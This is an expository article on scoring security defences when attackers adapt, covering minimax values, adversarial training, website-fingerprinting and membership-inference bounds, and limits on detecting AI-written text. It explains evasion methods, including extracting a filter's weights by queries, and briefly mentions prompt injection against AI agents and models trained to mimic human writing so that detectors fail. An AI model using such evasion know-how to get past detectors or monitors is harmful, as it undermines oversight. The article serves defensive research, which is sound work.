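# Evaluating defences when attacker and defender respond to each other

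## Attackers, defenders and what it means to respond

A security classifier is a program that sorts inputs into harmless and harmful when some of the people who supply them benefit from its mistakes. Spam filters, malware scanners, intrusion detectors and the filters around language models are examples. Researchers judge such a defence by its error rate under attack. That rate depends on which attack they run and whether the attacker chose it before or after seeing the defence.

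Spam filtering is an everyday example. A Bayesian filter, a common kind in the early 2000s, learns from past mail how strongly each word indicates spam or ordinary mail, then combines the evidence from the words in each new message. Graham (2003) wrote in *So Far, So Good* that spammers could get past such a filter only by using more words it associates with ordinary mail or fewer words it associates with spam. Any spammer who can guess what the filter has learned can use either method.

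Ordinary machine learning does not account for this. *Adversarial Classification* (Domingos, 2004) observed that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume the data arise independently of the person mining them, whereas spammers, fraudsters and intruders alter the data to avoid detection. Regular retraining can keep up with mail that changes for innocent reasons. But when spammers rewrite their messages because of the filter, the data depend on the classifier, so replacing the classifier changes the data again.

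### Adversarial examples and threat models

Image classifiers have the same weakness. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, lists a well-known case in which a classifier labelled altered images of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The change can be so small that a person still sees a stop sign, or doesn't notice the change.

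Take a classifier $g$ and an image $x$ whose true label is $y$. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an altered image $x'$ that is close to $x$ but for which $g(x') \neq y$. The attack is targeted if the attacker needs one particular wrong label $t$, so that $g(x') = t$. A common measure of closeness is the largest change to any single pixel. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives 8/255 as an example of a limit on that change, which is eight steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

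The limit is part of the threat model, which states what the attacker may change and know, and what resources they may use. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It treats the model as part of the defence, because without it no experiment could show the defence's claims to be false. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size, an attack that needs larger changes may be worth publishing, but it does not disprove the claim. The right limits also vary with the subject. A malware writer can change as much of a program as they like so long as it still does its damage, and the only error they want is for malware to be classified as benign.

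This scheme fits language models badly. Someone who wants forbidden instructions from a chatbot can send any text, because the instructions do the same harm however odd the prompt is. There is no equivalent of the limit on how much an attacker may change a picture, and Rando and colleagues give this as one reason why attacks and defences for language models are so hard to compare.

### Three ways to score a defence

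Let $u$ stand for the defence (say, the settings of a filter) and $v$ for the attack. The loss $f(u, v)$ is the harm the defender suffers when the two meet, most often an error rate. Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, write it for a classifier $g$ as

$$f(u, v) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(g(z(x_i; v); u),\, y_i\big),$$

where $z(x_i; v)$ is the $i$-th input after the attacker has altered it, $y_i$ is its true label and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The attacker wants $f$ high and the defender wants it low. Their interests are exactly opposed, which makes this a zero-sum game. The threat model fixes the set of attacks from which $v$ may come.

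Three different numbers follow from this one function.

- $f(u, v_0)$ is the loss under a static attack $v_0$, one that the attacker fixed before the defender chose $u$. It answers the question: does this defence stop the attack we already know?
- $\max_v f(u, v)$ is the loss when the attacker studies $u$ and uses the most damaging attack the threat model allows. It answers: how badly can this defence fail?
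- $\min_u \max_v f(u, v)$ is the minimax value, the lowest loss that a defender can guarantee when the attacker sees the defence and responds. It answers: how well could any defence do here?

An example with invented numbers shows how much they can differ. Suppose a firm can choose among three filters and spammers among three ways of writing. Each entry gives the percentage of mail that a filter sorts wrongly when spammers write in a given way.

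| Filter | Plain spam ($v_0$) | Padded with good words | Bad words disguised | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: weighs every word | 2 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| B: ignores good words | 5 | 5 | 45 | 45 |
| C: ignores good words, undoes disguises | 9 | 10 | 15 | 15 |

Filter A has the lowest loss on plain spam, at 2 per cent. But spammers who know that the firm uses A will pad their messages, which raises the loss to 60 per cent. Filter C has the highest loss of the three on plain spam, but its worst-case loss is 15 per cent, which is the minimax value.

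The 60 per cent shows that A is weak, but not whether a better filter exists. Finding that out requires comparing all the filters. The minimax value depends on both the available defences and the permitted attacks. Without C, for example, it becomes 45.

The true worst-case loss of any defence is at least as high as the minimax value. But testers seldom find the worst attack on a complicated classifier, so the loss they report may be lower than the true worst case and can lie on either side of the minimax value. Filter A's 2 per cent, for example, is well below 15 per cent, the lowest loss that any filter in the table can guarantee.

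In the minimax value, the defender commits first and the attacker replies. Hamm and Mehra consider this the natural order because the defence is often public knowledge. If the attacker has to commit first, the value is never higher and may be lower.

### Best responses and adversarial training

A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed strategy of the other side. The spammer's best response to filter A is padding, and the firm's best response to padding is filter B. The spammer's best response to B is to disguise the bad words, and the firm's best response to that is filter C. In the table, the chain stops there because disguise is also the best attack on C, but in general such a chain need not stop.

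Adversarial training, a widely used way of hardening a classifier, builds responses into the learning process. The defender generates adversarial examples against the current classifier, adds them to the training data with their correct labels, trains again, and repeats. In the formulation that Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, give, the aim is to solve

$$\min_{u} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(g(x + \delta; u),\, y\big) \Big].$$

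$\delta$ is the change to the input, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change the threat model permits. The expression after the minimum sign is the adversarial risk, which is the classifier's expected error when the attacker alters every input in the worst permitted way. Adversarial training therefore aims at the minimax value. How close it gets depends on how well the defender can compute the inner maximum. For a neural network, this is usually too hard to compute exactly, so the defender uses a practical attack instead. If that attack is weak, or if the defender trains once on a stock of old adversarial examples and stops, the resulting classifier is a best response to those examples. The firm in the table that meets padded spam and installs filter B is in the same position.

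### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how it works and may only be able to submit inputs and read the answers. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) makes a related distinction between static information about a model, such as its parameters, and query-based information, which arrives one answer at a time as numerical scores or labels alone.

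Query access can be worth a great deal. Consider a filter that computes a weighted sum $\phi(x) = \sum_i x(i)w(i)$ over $n$ features of a message and flags the message when the sum exceeds a threshold $T$. An attacker who knows the weights $w$ can work out the smallest change that succeeds: shift $x$ directly against $w$ until the sum drops just below $T$. Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), in *Information Forensics and Security*, explain how an attacker who sees only verdicts can catch up. The attacker takes an input that the filter passes and one that it flags, and repeatedly halves the distance between them to find a point on the boundary. After $n$ such searches the attacker has $n$ boundary points. Because the boundary is flat, those points are enough to estimate $w$, and the white-box attack is available after all. (A curved boundary makes the job harder, though still possible.)

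Cryptographers have long planned for this sort of leak. Kerckhoffs's principle, from 1883, holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. The opposite policy is called security through obscurity. In cryptography, the algorithm is public and only a key stays secret. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and allow a defender a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by queries. Fresh random noise for every input qualifies, provided the attacker is assumed to know its distribution. A single random vector that the defender adds to every output does not qualify, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The weights of the linear filter do not qualify either, because an attacker can also extract them by queries.

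Researchers disagree about how much knowledge to grant the attacker beyond the design. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a compelling threat model gives the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the right to submit queries. Carlini and colleagues prefer full white-box access for evaluation, because a defence that survives it will also survive black-box attackers, while the converse does not hold. Barni and colleagues object that perfect knowledge is sometimes out of an attacker's reach, and that defences built for the worst case may reduce everyday performance too much. They would model the limits on each side's knowledge in a game and compute the result when both play optimally. This dispute is about the threat model and does not challenge Kerckhoffs's principle, since Barni and colleagues also want secrecy to rest in a key. A minimax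 value computed for an all-knowing attacker remains a valid guarantee against a less informed one, though it may be a pessimistic forecast.

### Three meanings of "adaptive"

The word "adaptive" can be confusing in this literature. In adversarial machine learning, it usually describes an attack designed or optimised for the particular defence it faces. Its opposite is the static attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which concerns hostile instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads, describes static attacks as fixed templates that take no account of the deployed defence. The distinction matters because many published defences passed static tests and then failed against attacks designed for them.

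Elsewhere "adaptive" describes an attacker who learns from one query to the next. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) uses different terms for spam, calling an attack passive when the spammer adds words without any feedback and active when the spammer finds out what happened to earlier messages. *Dynamic Algorithms Against an Adaptive Adversary* (2021) uses a formal version from the theory of algorithms, in which an adversary and an algorithm take turns and each new input may depend on all the algorithm's previous outputs. An oblivious adversary has to choose inputs without seeing the algorithm's random choices.

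*Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026) illustrates the difference with a computer that keeps one of two memory pages in a fast cache. Whenever a request misses the cache, a coin flip decides which page the cache holds next. This algorithm's protection depends entirely on the adversary not seeing the coin. An adversary who sees it can make every request miss by always asking for the absent page, while one who cannot see it has only a $1/2^n$ chance of making all $n$ requests miss.

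Designing an attack for a particular defence and adjusting it to the defence's responses are separate abilities. A spammer with a stolen copy of the filter can write a message that gets past it and send that message without any feedback. A stock program that probes a classifier thousands of times, adjusting after each response, is still a static attack if its author wrote it without considering the defence it now faces. In the notation above, such a program is a single $v_0$ that happens to contain rules for reacting. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), a study of language models that grade other models' output, has separate entries in its list of untested threats for attackers who know the filtering rules and for attackers who read intermediate replies and change their later turns. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) combines the two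 abilities, defining an adaptive attack as one in which the adversary may query the defended system and refine the attack. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues propose the labels "adapted" for attacks designed to get round the defence and "self-adaptive" for attacks that tune themselves to its responses. They argue that a trustworthy test needs both properties, because otherwise the defence will look stronger than it is.

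Finally, the defender may be the one who changes. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries so that the defender can recognise when a series of them is a search for an adversarial example. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) starts from the problem that an attacker targeting language-model agents keeps learning about a static defence over repeated encounters, while the defence does not learn from them.

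The three measures can still apply to a defender who reacts. If the defender fixes the rule for reacting in advance, that rule is itself a choice of $u$, and an attacker who knows it can plan around it. Chen and colleagues did this themselves, introducing a class of attacks that disguise the connection between queries. But if the defender redesigns the system after each attack, there is no single $u$ to score, only a sequence of defences and replies.

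### Privacy turns the roles around

So far the defender has run the classifier and the attacker has altered the data. In many privacy problems it is the other way about. Hamm and Mehra describe a defender who transforms personal data, such as a record of someone's online activity, before releasing it, and an attacker who trains a classifier to recover something sensitive from the result, such as the person's identity. Now $u$ is the transformation and $v$ is the classifier. The defender's loss rises with the accuracy of the attacker's inference:

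$$f(u, v) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(z(x; u),\, y;\, v)\big],$$

where $y$ is the sensitive fact and $\ell$ the attacker's own penalty for guessing it wrongly. The defender still moves first, since the privacy mechanism may be public, and $\min_u \max_v f(u, v)$ keeps its meaning as the best guarantee available.

For an attacker on privacy, the best response is ordinary machine learning: collect transformed data and fit a classifier to them. A defence can easily pass a static test, in which a classifier trained on the original data is applied to the transformed data. The classifier may fail merely because nobody has retrained it, while everything it used to detect remains in the data in another form. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026), on attacks that infer whether particular data went into a training set, distinguishes static evaluation, which tests whether a fixed attack fails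 after the defence, from adaptive evaluation, which tests whether the signal is still there once the attacker knows the defence and changes the statistic.

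## The best attack on a fixed defence, and what it leaves out

Retraining an attack on defended data makes the test fairer, but the result still depends on which classifier the tester chose, and a better classifier may appear a year later. For some defences, researchers can calculate or estimate how well the best possible attack would do without having to search for it.

This works because a fixed defence gives the attacker data with a fixed probability distribution. Let $y$ be the secret, such as the web page that someone visited, and let $x$ be what the attacker observes after the defence has altered the data. For each $x$, every possible secret has some probability $P(y \mid x)$. The attacker's best guess is the most probable secret, and that guess is wrong with probability $1 - \max_y P(y \mid x)$. Averaging over all observations gives the Bayes error:

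$$R^* = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[1 - \max_y P(y \mid x)\Big].$$

No attack that sees only $x$ can have an error below $R^*$, because $R^*$ is the error from making the best possible guess at each $x$. If the loss $f(u, v)$ is the attacker's accuracy, then $1 - R^*$ equals $\max_v f(u, v)$ for the fixed defence $u$, where $v$ can be any classifier.

Suppose a user is equally likely to visit page 1 or page 2, and an eavesdropper sees only whether the page loads quickly. In this invented example, page 1 loads quickly 80 per cent of the time and page 2 loads quickly 30 per cent of the time. The best attacker guesses page 1 after a quick load and page 2 after a slow one, and is wrong 25 per cent of the time. If a defence delays page 1 so that only half its loads are quick, the same rule is still best, but its error rate rises to 40 per cent.

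### Bounds on website fingerprinting

Tor is a network that hides what its users do online by sending their encrypted traffic through a chain of relays. An internet provider that watches a user's connection to the first relay can see when each packet passes and in which direction, but it cannot read the traffic or see where it is going. Pages have different images and scripts, so they produce different traffic patterns, and guessing the page from the pattern is called website fingerprinting. Defences change these patterns by adding dummy packets or delaying real ones. The attacker loads a set of pages through Tor using the same defence as the victim, trains a classifier on the recorded traffic, and applies it to the victim's traffic.

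For more than a decade, researchers mostly judged such defences by the best published attack. An early, more general method assumed an attacker with a lookup table of every packet sequence each page can produce, who errs only when several pages produce exactly the same sequence. But because of network noise, two loads of the same page rarely match exactly. For Tamaraw, a defence that sends packets at fixed intervals and pads their number to a multiple of a set amount, this method gave a minimum error of 91 per cent, but an existing attack already had a lower error of 86.6 per cent.

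*Bayes, not Naïve* (Cherubin, 2017) made that comparison and proposed a bound that tolerates noise. The paper describes an attacker as a pair $(\Phi, T)$. The feature set $\Phi$ turns a packet sequence into a list of numbers, such as the count of incoming packets, and $T$ is the algorithm that trains a classifier on those lists. When the defence and $\Phi$ are fixed, the lists have a fixed distribution, and no choice of $T$ can produce a classifier with an expected error below the Bayes error of that distribution.

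Nobody knows that distribution, so Cherubin estimated its Bayes error from the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new observation the label of the most similar one on record. With unlimited data, the nearest record is practically identical to the new observation, so its label amounts to a second independent draw from the same $P(y \mid x)$. The classifier errs whenever the two draws differ. If two secrets have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the best guess is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the nearest neighbour 18 per cent. Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that for $L$ possible labels the nearest-neighbour error $R^{NN}$ satisfies, in the limit,

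$$R^* \le R^{NN} \le R^*\left(2 - \frac{L}{L-1}R^*\right).$$

Let $G = (L-1)/L$ be the error of random guessing when all labels are equally likely. Solving the right-hand inequality for $R^*$, and putting in the nearest-neighbour error measured on the data, gives the estimate

$$\hat{R}^* = G - \sqrt{G\,(G - \hat{R}^{NN})}.$$

With 100 pages, a nearest-neighbour error of 73.3 per cent gives a bound of 48.6 per cent.

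An attacker who is wrong 50 per cent of the time does no better than a coin toss when there are two pages, but does well when there are a hundred. Cherubin therefore divided the bound by $G$ to get a privacy score $\varepsilon$. A defence is $(\varepsilon, \Phi)$-private if it has that score for the feature set $\Phi$. A score of 1 means attackers who use those features can do no better than guess, and a score near 0 means some attacker who uses them is nearly always right.

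The data came from 100 pages, each loaded 90 times over Tor. In the closed-world setting, the victim visits only those pages, which favours the attacker. The table gives the lowest bound from any tested feature set and the median overheads.

| Defence | Bound on attacker's error (%) | $\varepsilon$ | Extra packets (%) | Extra time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Decoy Pages: loads a random second page | 42.6 | 0.43 | 134.4 | 59.0 |
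| WTF-PAD: fills gaps with dummy packets | 48.6 | 0.49 | 247.0 | 0 |
| BuFLO: constant rate for a minimum time | 56.9 | 0.58 | 110.1 | 79.1 |
| CS-BuFLO: rate follows the network's capacity | 61.9 | 0.63 | 67.2 | 575.6 |
| Tamaraw | 69.0 | 0.70 | 257.6 | 341.4 |

The ranking depends on the attacker's goal. When the attacker only has to tell one page from all others, Decoy Pages and BuFLO both score 0.29, Tamaraw 0.25 and WTF-PAD 0.18. These scores are averages over pages, and individual pages vary widely. No other defence protected its most exposed page better than Tamaraw did, yet Tamaraw's bound for that page was only 2.9 per cent.

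### How Deep Fingerprinting got past the bound

Cherubin's bounds cover every classifier, existing or future, that uses the chosen features, but not an attacker with better features. Using the whole packet sequence as the feature set would in principle remove this limitation, since no transformation of the data can lower the Bayes error. But the space of packet sequences is so large that, with 90 loads per page, even the nearest record is usually far away. The bounds Cherubin computed from full sequences were higher than those from hand-made features, so the full-sequence bounds were not valid lower bounds.

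Cherubin argued that relying on known features was reasonable because they had hardly improved since 2014. This was true for Tamaraw, whose bound was 69.0 per cent with both the 2014 features and those from the best attack of 2016. But the bound for WTF-PAD was still falling when Cherubin published. It was 60.2 per cent with the 2014 features, then 54.9 and 48.6 per cent with two feature sets from 2016.

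A year later, Sirinam and Juarez (2018) presented an attack in *Deep Fingerprinting* that needs no hand-made features. A neural network learns which patterns matter from the directions of the first 5,000 packets, coded as +1 and −1. Against WTF-PAD, the attack identified the page 90.7 per cent of the time, an error of 9.3 per cent compared with Cherubin's bound of 48.6 per cent.

The two figures are not directly comparable. Sirinam and Juarez used 95 sites with 1,000 loads each, over ten times as many loads per site as Cherubin. *Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense* (2015), which first evaluated WTF-PAD, had used 100 sites with 40 loads each. WTF-PAD also added 64 per cent to the traffic in the 2018 experiment, compared with 247 per cent in Cherubin's. These differences affected the results. The older attack k-FP, whose features had produced the 48.6 per cent bound, had an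 error of 31.0 per cent on the 2018 data, well below that bound. New features therefore cannot explain the whole gap between 48.6 and 9.3 per cent. The new features or the new classifier do explain the drop from 31.0 to 9.3 per cent, because both attacks were tested on the same data.

In *DeepSE-WF*, Veicht, Renggli and Barradas (2022) separated the effects of features and data more cleanly. They trained a neural network on defended traffic, used the output of its last layers as features and applied the nearest-neighbour formula to traffic that the network had not seen. One test used FRONT, a defence that scatters a random number of dummy packets over the beginning of each page load. With 90 loads per page, the estimated Bayes error was 67 per cent with Cherubin's method and about 48 per cent with the learned features. Increasing the number of loads per page to 4,500 lowered the estimate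 from the learned features to about 10 per cent, a larger drop than the better features had produced.

For WTF-PAD, the estimate with 4,500 loads was 4.2 per cent with one network design and 2.2 per cent with another. For Tamaraw, the estimate stayed between 85 and 87 per cent with every design, and extra data did not reduce it. Sirinam and Juarez suggest that the results differ because Tamaraw makes the whole stream regular, while WTF-PAD randomly disturbs some of the patterns in a page load and leaves others nearly intact. Their kind of network can find a telling pattern wherever it occurs.

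Cover and Hart's inequality holds for unlimited data. With a finite sample, the nearest-neighbour error is usually too high, so the bound computed from it can exceed the true Bayes error. Veicht and colleagues call theirs an estimate for this reason, and Cherubin acknowledges that nobody can prove how fast such estimates converge without further assumptions about the data. Experiments give firmer evidence for an upper limit, because the Bayes error cannot be higher than the error of an actual attack. One attack in the 2022 tests had an error of 3.3 per cent against WTF-PAD, so the Bayes error there is no higher than that, apart from sampling error.

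A bound on an attacker's accuracy can fail because it leaves out features the attacker can use, even when no estimation is involved. The defence Walkie-Talkie pairs each site with a decoy and pads both until their packets run in the same directions. An attacker who looks only at directions has to guess between the two and can be right at most half the time. Sirinam and Juarez's attack was right 49.7 per cent of the time with one guess and 98.4 per cent with two, so it nearly always found the correct pair. The 50 per cent limit does not apply to attackers who also use packet timing. Veicht and colleagues report that a later attack that did so, Tik-Tok, identified up to 97 per cent of page loads.

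### The best membership inference attack

In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The defence is the training procedure, including anything its owner does to keep the model from memorising records. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, derived the best attack on such a procedure.

Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the trained model, $z_1$ the record in question and $\lambda$ the attacker's prior probability that $z_1$ was in the training set. Training is partly random, so the same data can lead to many different $\theta$. Sablayrolles and colleagues assume that the probability of a given $\theta$ is proportional to

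$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i m_i\,\ell(\theta, z_i)\Big),$$

where $\ell$ is the model's loss on a record, $m_i$ is 1 for records in the training set and 0 for the rest, and the temperature $T$ is higher when training is more random. Suppose for the moment that the attacker knows the rest of the training set. Bayes' rule then compares the probability of $\theta$ if training included $z_1$ with its probability if training did not. The other records contribute equally to both and cancel, which leaves

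$$\log \frac{P(\theta \mid m_1 = 1)}{P(\theta \mid m_1 = 0)} = \frac{\tau(z_1) - \ell(\theta, z_1)}{T}.$$

The threshold $\tau(z_1)$ is roughly the loss that models trained without $z_1$ typically have on it. A loss below this threshold is evidence of membership. The attacker adds the prior log-odds $\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$ to the evidence from the loss and converts the sum into a probability. It then averages this probability over the possible training sets, because it does not actually know the rest of the data.

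This rule depends on the parameters only through the loss on $z_1$. So, under the assumption about training, an attacker with full access to the model has no advantage over one who can see only that loss.

The average covers far too many training sets to compute, so Sablayrolles and colleagues tested two approximations. One used the same threshold for every record, and the other used 30 extra models to estimate a separate threshold for each record. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with members and non-members equally common, the single threshold was right 77.1 per cent of the time and the separate thresholds 77.6 per cent, against 73.9 per cent for the best earlier attack. On the larger ImageNet collection, the single threshold was right 90.4 per cent of the time for one network trained on unaltered pictures, but 68.0 per cent when training applied strong random flips and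 crops. The exact rule might do better, so these accuracies are lower bounds on how much the models leak.

Differential privacy puts an upper limit on how sure an attacker can be that a record was in the training data. It guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability that training produces any given model by at most a set factor, whose logarithm is $\epsilon$ (unrelated to Cherubin's score). Sablayrolles and colleagues proved that under this guarantee the attacker's probability for membership cannot exceed $\lambda + \epsilon/4$. With even prior odds ($\lambda = 0.5$), an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 leaves the attacker at most 50.25 per cent sure.

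In *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025) introduced BASE, an attack that approximates the optimal rule with less computation. A faithful simulation would train a fresh batch of models for every record and every guess about the rest of the training set, whereas BASE reuses one batch for all of them. It matched or beat the leading attacks with much less computation than they needed. They also proved that one of those attacks, RMIA, ranks records in the same order as BASE when one of RMIA's settings has a particular value, so researchers had already found a version of the optimal rule using a different method.

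Lassila and colleagues then extended the rule to models trained on graphs, such as networks of linked users. In a graph, a record also influences the model's predictions for its neighbours, so the optimal attack includes a term for the change in the neighbours' losses. An attacker who looked only at the loss on the target, which is enough when records are independent, would miss part of the evidence.

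### The best detector of AI-written text

The same reasoning limits a defender who does the classifying. Suppose a detector has to decide whether a text came from a human source with distribution $P_H$ or an AI source with distribution $P_A$. The total variation distance between the sources,

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P_A(x) - P_H(x)|,$$

is 0 when they are identical and 1 when no text can come from both. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, shows in a few lines what this implies for the error. If both sources are equally likely, the best detector picks the more probable one for each text, and its average error is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$. At a distance of 0.2, this is 40 per cent.

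Researchers often score detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text. Guessing scores 0.5. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that every detector satisfies

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}.$$

The bound follows from Le Cam's lemma, a standard result that a detector's rate of false alarms and its rate of missed AI texts must add up to at least $1 - \mathrm{TV}$. If the detector wrongly flags a share $a$ of human texts, it can therefore catch at most a share $a + \mathrm{TV}$ of AI texts, or all of them if that sum exceeds 1. Averaging this limit over every $a$ from 0 to 1 gives the formula. For a distance of 0.2, the bound is $0.5 + 0.2 - 0.02 = 0.68$.

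Even the best detector may not reach this ceiling. Suppose the only evidence in a text is one yes-or-no trait, present in 60 per cent of AI texts and 40 per cent of human ones. The distance is again 0.2, but the best possible AUROC is 0.60. Sadasivan and colleagues show only that, for any human source, some AI source exists for which a detector reaches the ceiling.

The limit also depends on how much text the detector sees. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) considers a social media account whose many posts all come from the same source. If the posts are independent, the distance between the two sources' collections of posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows. In the yes-or-no example, a detector that takes the majority answer over 25 posts is wrong about 15 per cent of the time, down from 40 per cent for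 a single post.

More text helps a detector only while the sources differ. Sadasivan and colleagues note that an adversary can train a model to mimic a particular group of writers, which brings $P_A$ closer to $P_H$ and lowers the best performance any detector can achieve. Schnell objects to assuming two fixed sources, since there are many kinds of human writer and many AI models, and both keep changing. A detector that separates one pair of sources well may fail on another.

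Website fingerprinting has the same problem with the roles reversed. Cherubin assumes that the attacker's training data and the victim's traffic follow the same distribution, but pages change, and Sirinam and Juarez cite evidence that an attack's accuracy drops significantly after 10 to 14 days. Out-of-date training data hurts whoever runs the classifier, which is the attacker in fingerprinting and the defender in text detection. For the defender, a bound that ignores this problem is therefore cautious in fingerprinting but too optimistic in text detection. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) still lists such drift among the field's open challenges, together with users who load several pages at once.

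### From the best attack to the best defence

Even a perfect estimate of the Bayes error evaluates only one defence. Cherubin's table shows that attackers using the tested features can reach an accuracy of at most 51.4 per cent against WTF-PAD, which adds no delay. It does not show whether another way of adding dummy packets could limit them to 31 per cent, as Tamaraw does, without Tamaraw's delays.

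To find out, the defender would have to compare all the defences within a budget. Let $\mathcal{D}_c$ be the set of defences whose overhead is at most $c$, and let $D(p)$ be the traffic that defence $D$ produces from the packet sequence $p$. The lowest accuracy to which the defender can hold the best attacker is

$$\min_{D \in \mathcal{D}_c}\; \max_{g}\; P\big(g(D(p)) = y\big) \;=\; 1 - \max_{D \in \mathcal{D}_c} R^*(D),$$

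where $g$ ranges over all classifiers. This is the minimax value. The Bayes error supplies the inner maximum, and the outer minimum is what the bounds in this section lack.

The outer step is easy when the defender can choose only from the six rows of the table. If no delay is allowed, the best choice is WTF-PAD, with a value of 51.4 per cent. If the defence can add up to 150 per cent extra packets and 100 per cent extra time, the best choice is BuFLO, at 43.1 per cent. With no limit on either, it is Tamaraw, at 31.0 per cent. But defenders can choose among countless rules for padding and delaying packets, and each rule needs its own estimate. One round of the method of Veicht and colleagues takes about 25 minutes on a laptop for the smaller data set and up to four hours on a graphics processor for the larger.

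An automated search would also exploit any flaw in the estimate. If the estimator overlooks some kind of evidence, the search will favour defences that leak through that evidence, because they appear to be the most secure. Walkie-Talkie, which was designed by hand, has a similar flaw because it equalises packet directions but leaves the timing exposed. A search for the best defence therefore has to retrain a capable attacker against each candidate, as some privacy defences now do during training.

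## How the order of moves changes the bound

The minimax value assumes that the defender commits first, so it can overstate the loss when the attacker has to commit first. A bound is therefore useful only if it assumes the order in which the two sides actually move.

### Why moving second never hurts

Suppose an attacker commits to $v$ and the defender then picks the reply $u$ that minimises the loss $f(u, v)$. An attacker who expects this reply chooses the $v$ that maximises $\min_u f(u, v)$. The resulting loss is the maximin value, $\max_v \min_u f(u, v)$, which is the highest loss an attacker can guarantee when the defender sees the attack and responds.

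The maximin value is never higher than the minimax value. For any defence $u$ and any attack $v$,

$$\min_{u'} f(u', v) \;\le\; f(u, v) \;\le\; \max_{v'} f(u, v').$$

The first inequality holds because $u$ is one of the defences $u'$, and the second because $v$ is one of the attacks $v'$. The left end depends only on $v$ and the right end only on $u$. So the left end stays below or equal to the right even when the attacker picks the $v$ that makes the left end largest and the defender picks the $u$ that makes the right end smallest:

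$$\max_v \min_u f(u, v) \;\le\; \min_u \max_v f(u, v).$$

The difference between the two sides of the inequality is the duality gap. The University of Michigan's *Minimax theorems* points out that this inequality means going second is an advantage for either player, although in many problems the advantage is zero.

The gap is zero for the firm with three spam filters because filter C limits the loss to 15 per cent, and spammers who commit to disguising bad words cause at least that much loss whichever filter the firm picks.

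Without filter C, a firm that commits first should choose B, and spammers will reply with disguise, for a loss of 45 per cent. Spammers who commit first should choose disguise, and the firm will reply with A, for a loss of 40 per cent, which is 5 points lower. The best responses now form a cycle, in which the firm answers disguise with A, spammers answer A with padding, the firm answers padding with B, and spammers answer B with disguise.

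The attacker and defender may also choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, proved that if both may choose at random, the resulting value is at least the maximin and at most the minimax.

### Who commits first

In a Stackelberg game, or leader-follower game, one side commits to a choice and the other sees it and replies. The owner of a deployed classifier is normally the leader, both because the defence may be public and because the attacker can usually adapt faster. A spam filter may stay the same for weeks, while a spammer whose message is rejected can try another within minutes.

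For this order of play, Gao and colleagues showed that a best defence exists among neural networks of a given width and depth, provided their weights stay within fixed limits. This defence is the exact solution of the adversarial training problem, but the proof does not guarantee that training will find it.

In facial recognition, the order of moves can change between the same two parties. Fawkes, a program with over 500,000 downloads, slightly alters people's photos before they post them. A face recogniser trained on the altered photos should then fail to recognise the same people in ordinary pictures. The user, who is the defender here, has to move first. The user can't change the alteration once a company has copied the photo, so the alteration has to work against every recogniser the company might ever train.

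In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) found that altering photos with Fawkes did not protect users from facial recognition. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and was ineffective against MagFace, a recogniser released in March 2021. MagFace's developers did not have to know about Fawkes, and a company could wait for the better recogniser and apply it to the old photos. A company that did not want to wait could run Fawkes on its own pictures and train a recogniser to ignore the alterations. But if the user instead wears a disguise in front of a camera, the recogniser is already in place and the user moves second. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that this order favours the user, who can adapt to the recogniser.

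Some defenders try to gain the second move by changing the classifier after the altered inputs arrive. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) divides these methods into those that clean up the input and those that adjust the model's parameters or internal state. But they all follow a rule that the defender chose in advance. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, assume that the attacker knows this rule. If the rule $\Gamma$ turns an altered batch of inputs $z$ into a new classifier $\Gamma(z)$, the attacker solves

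$$\max_z f(\Gamma(z), z).$$

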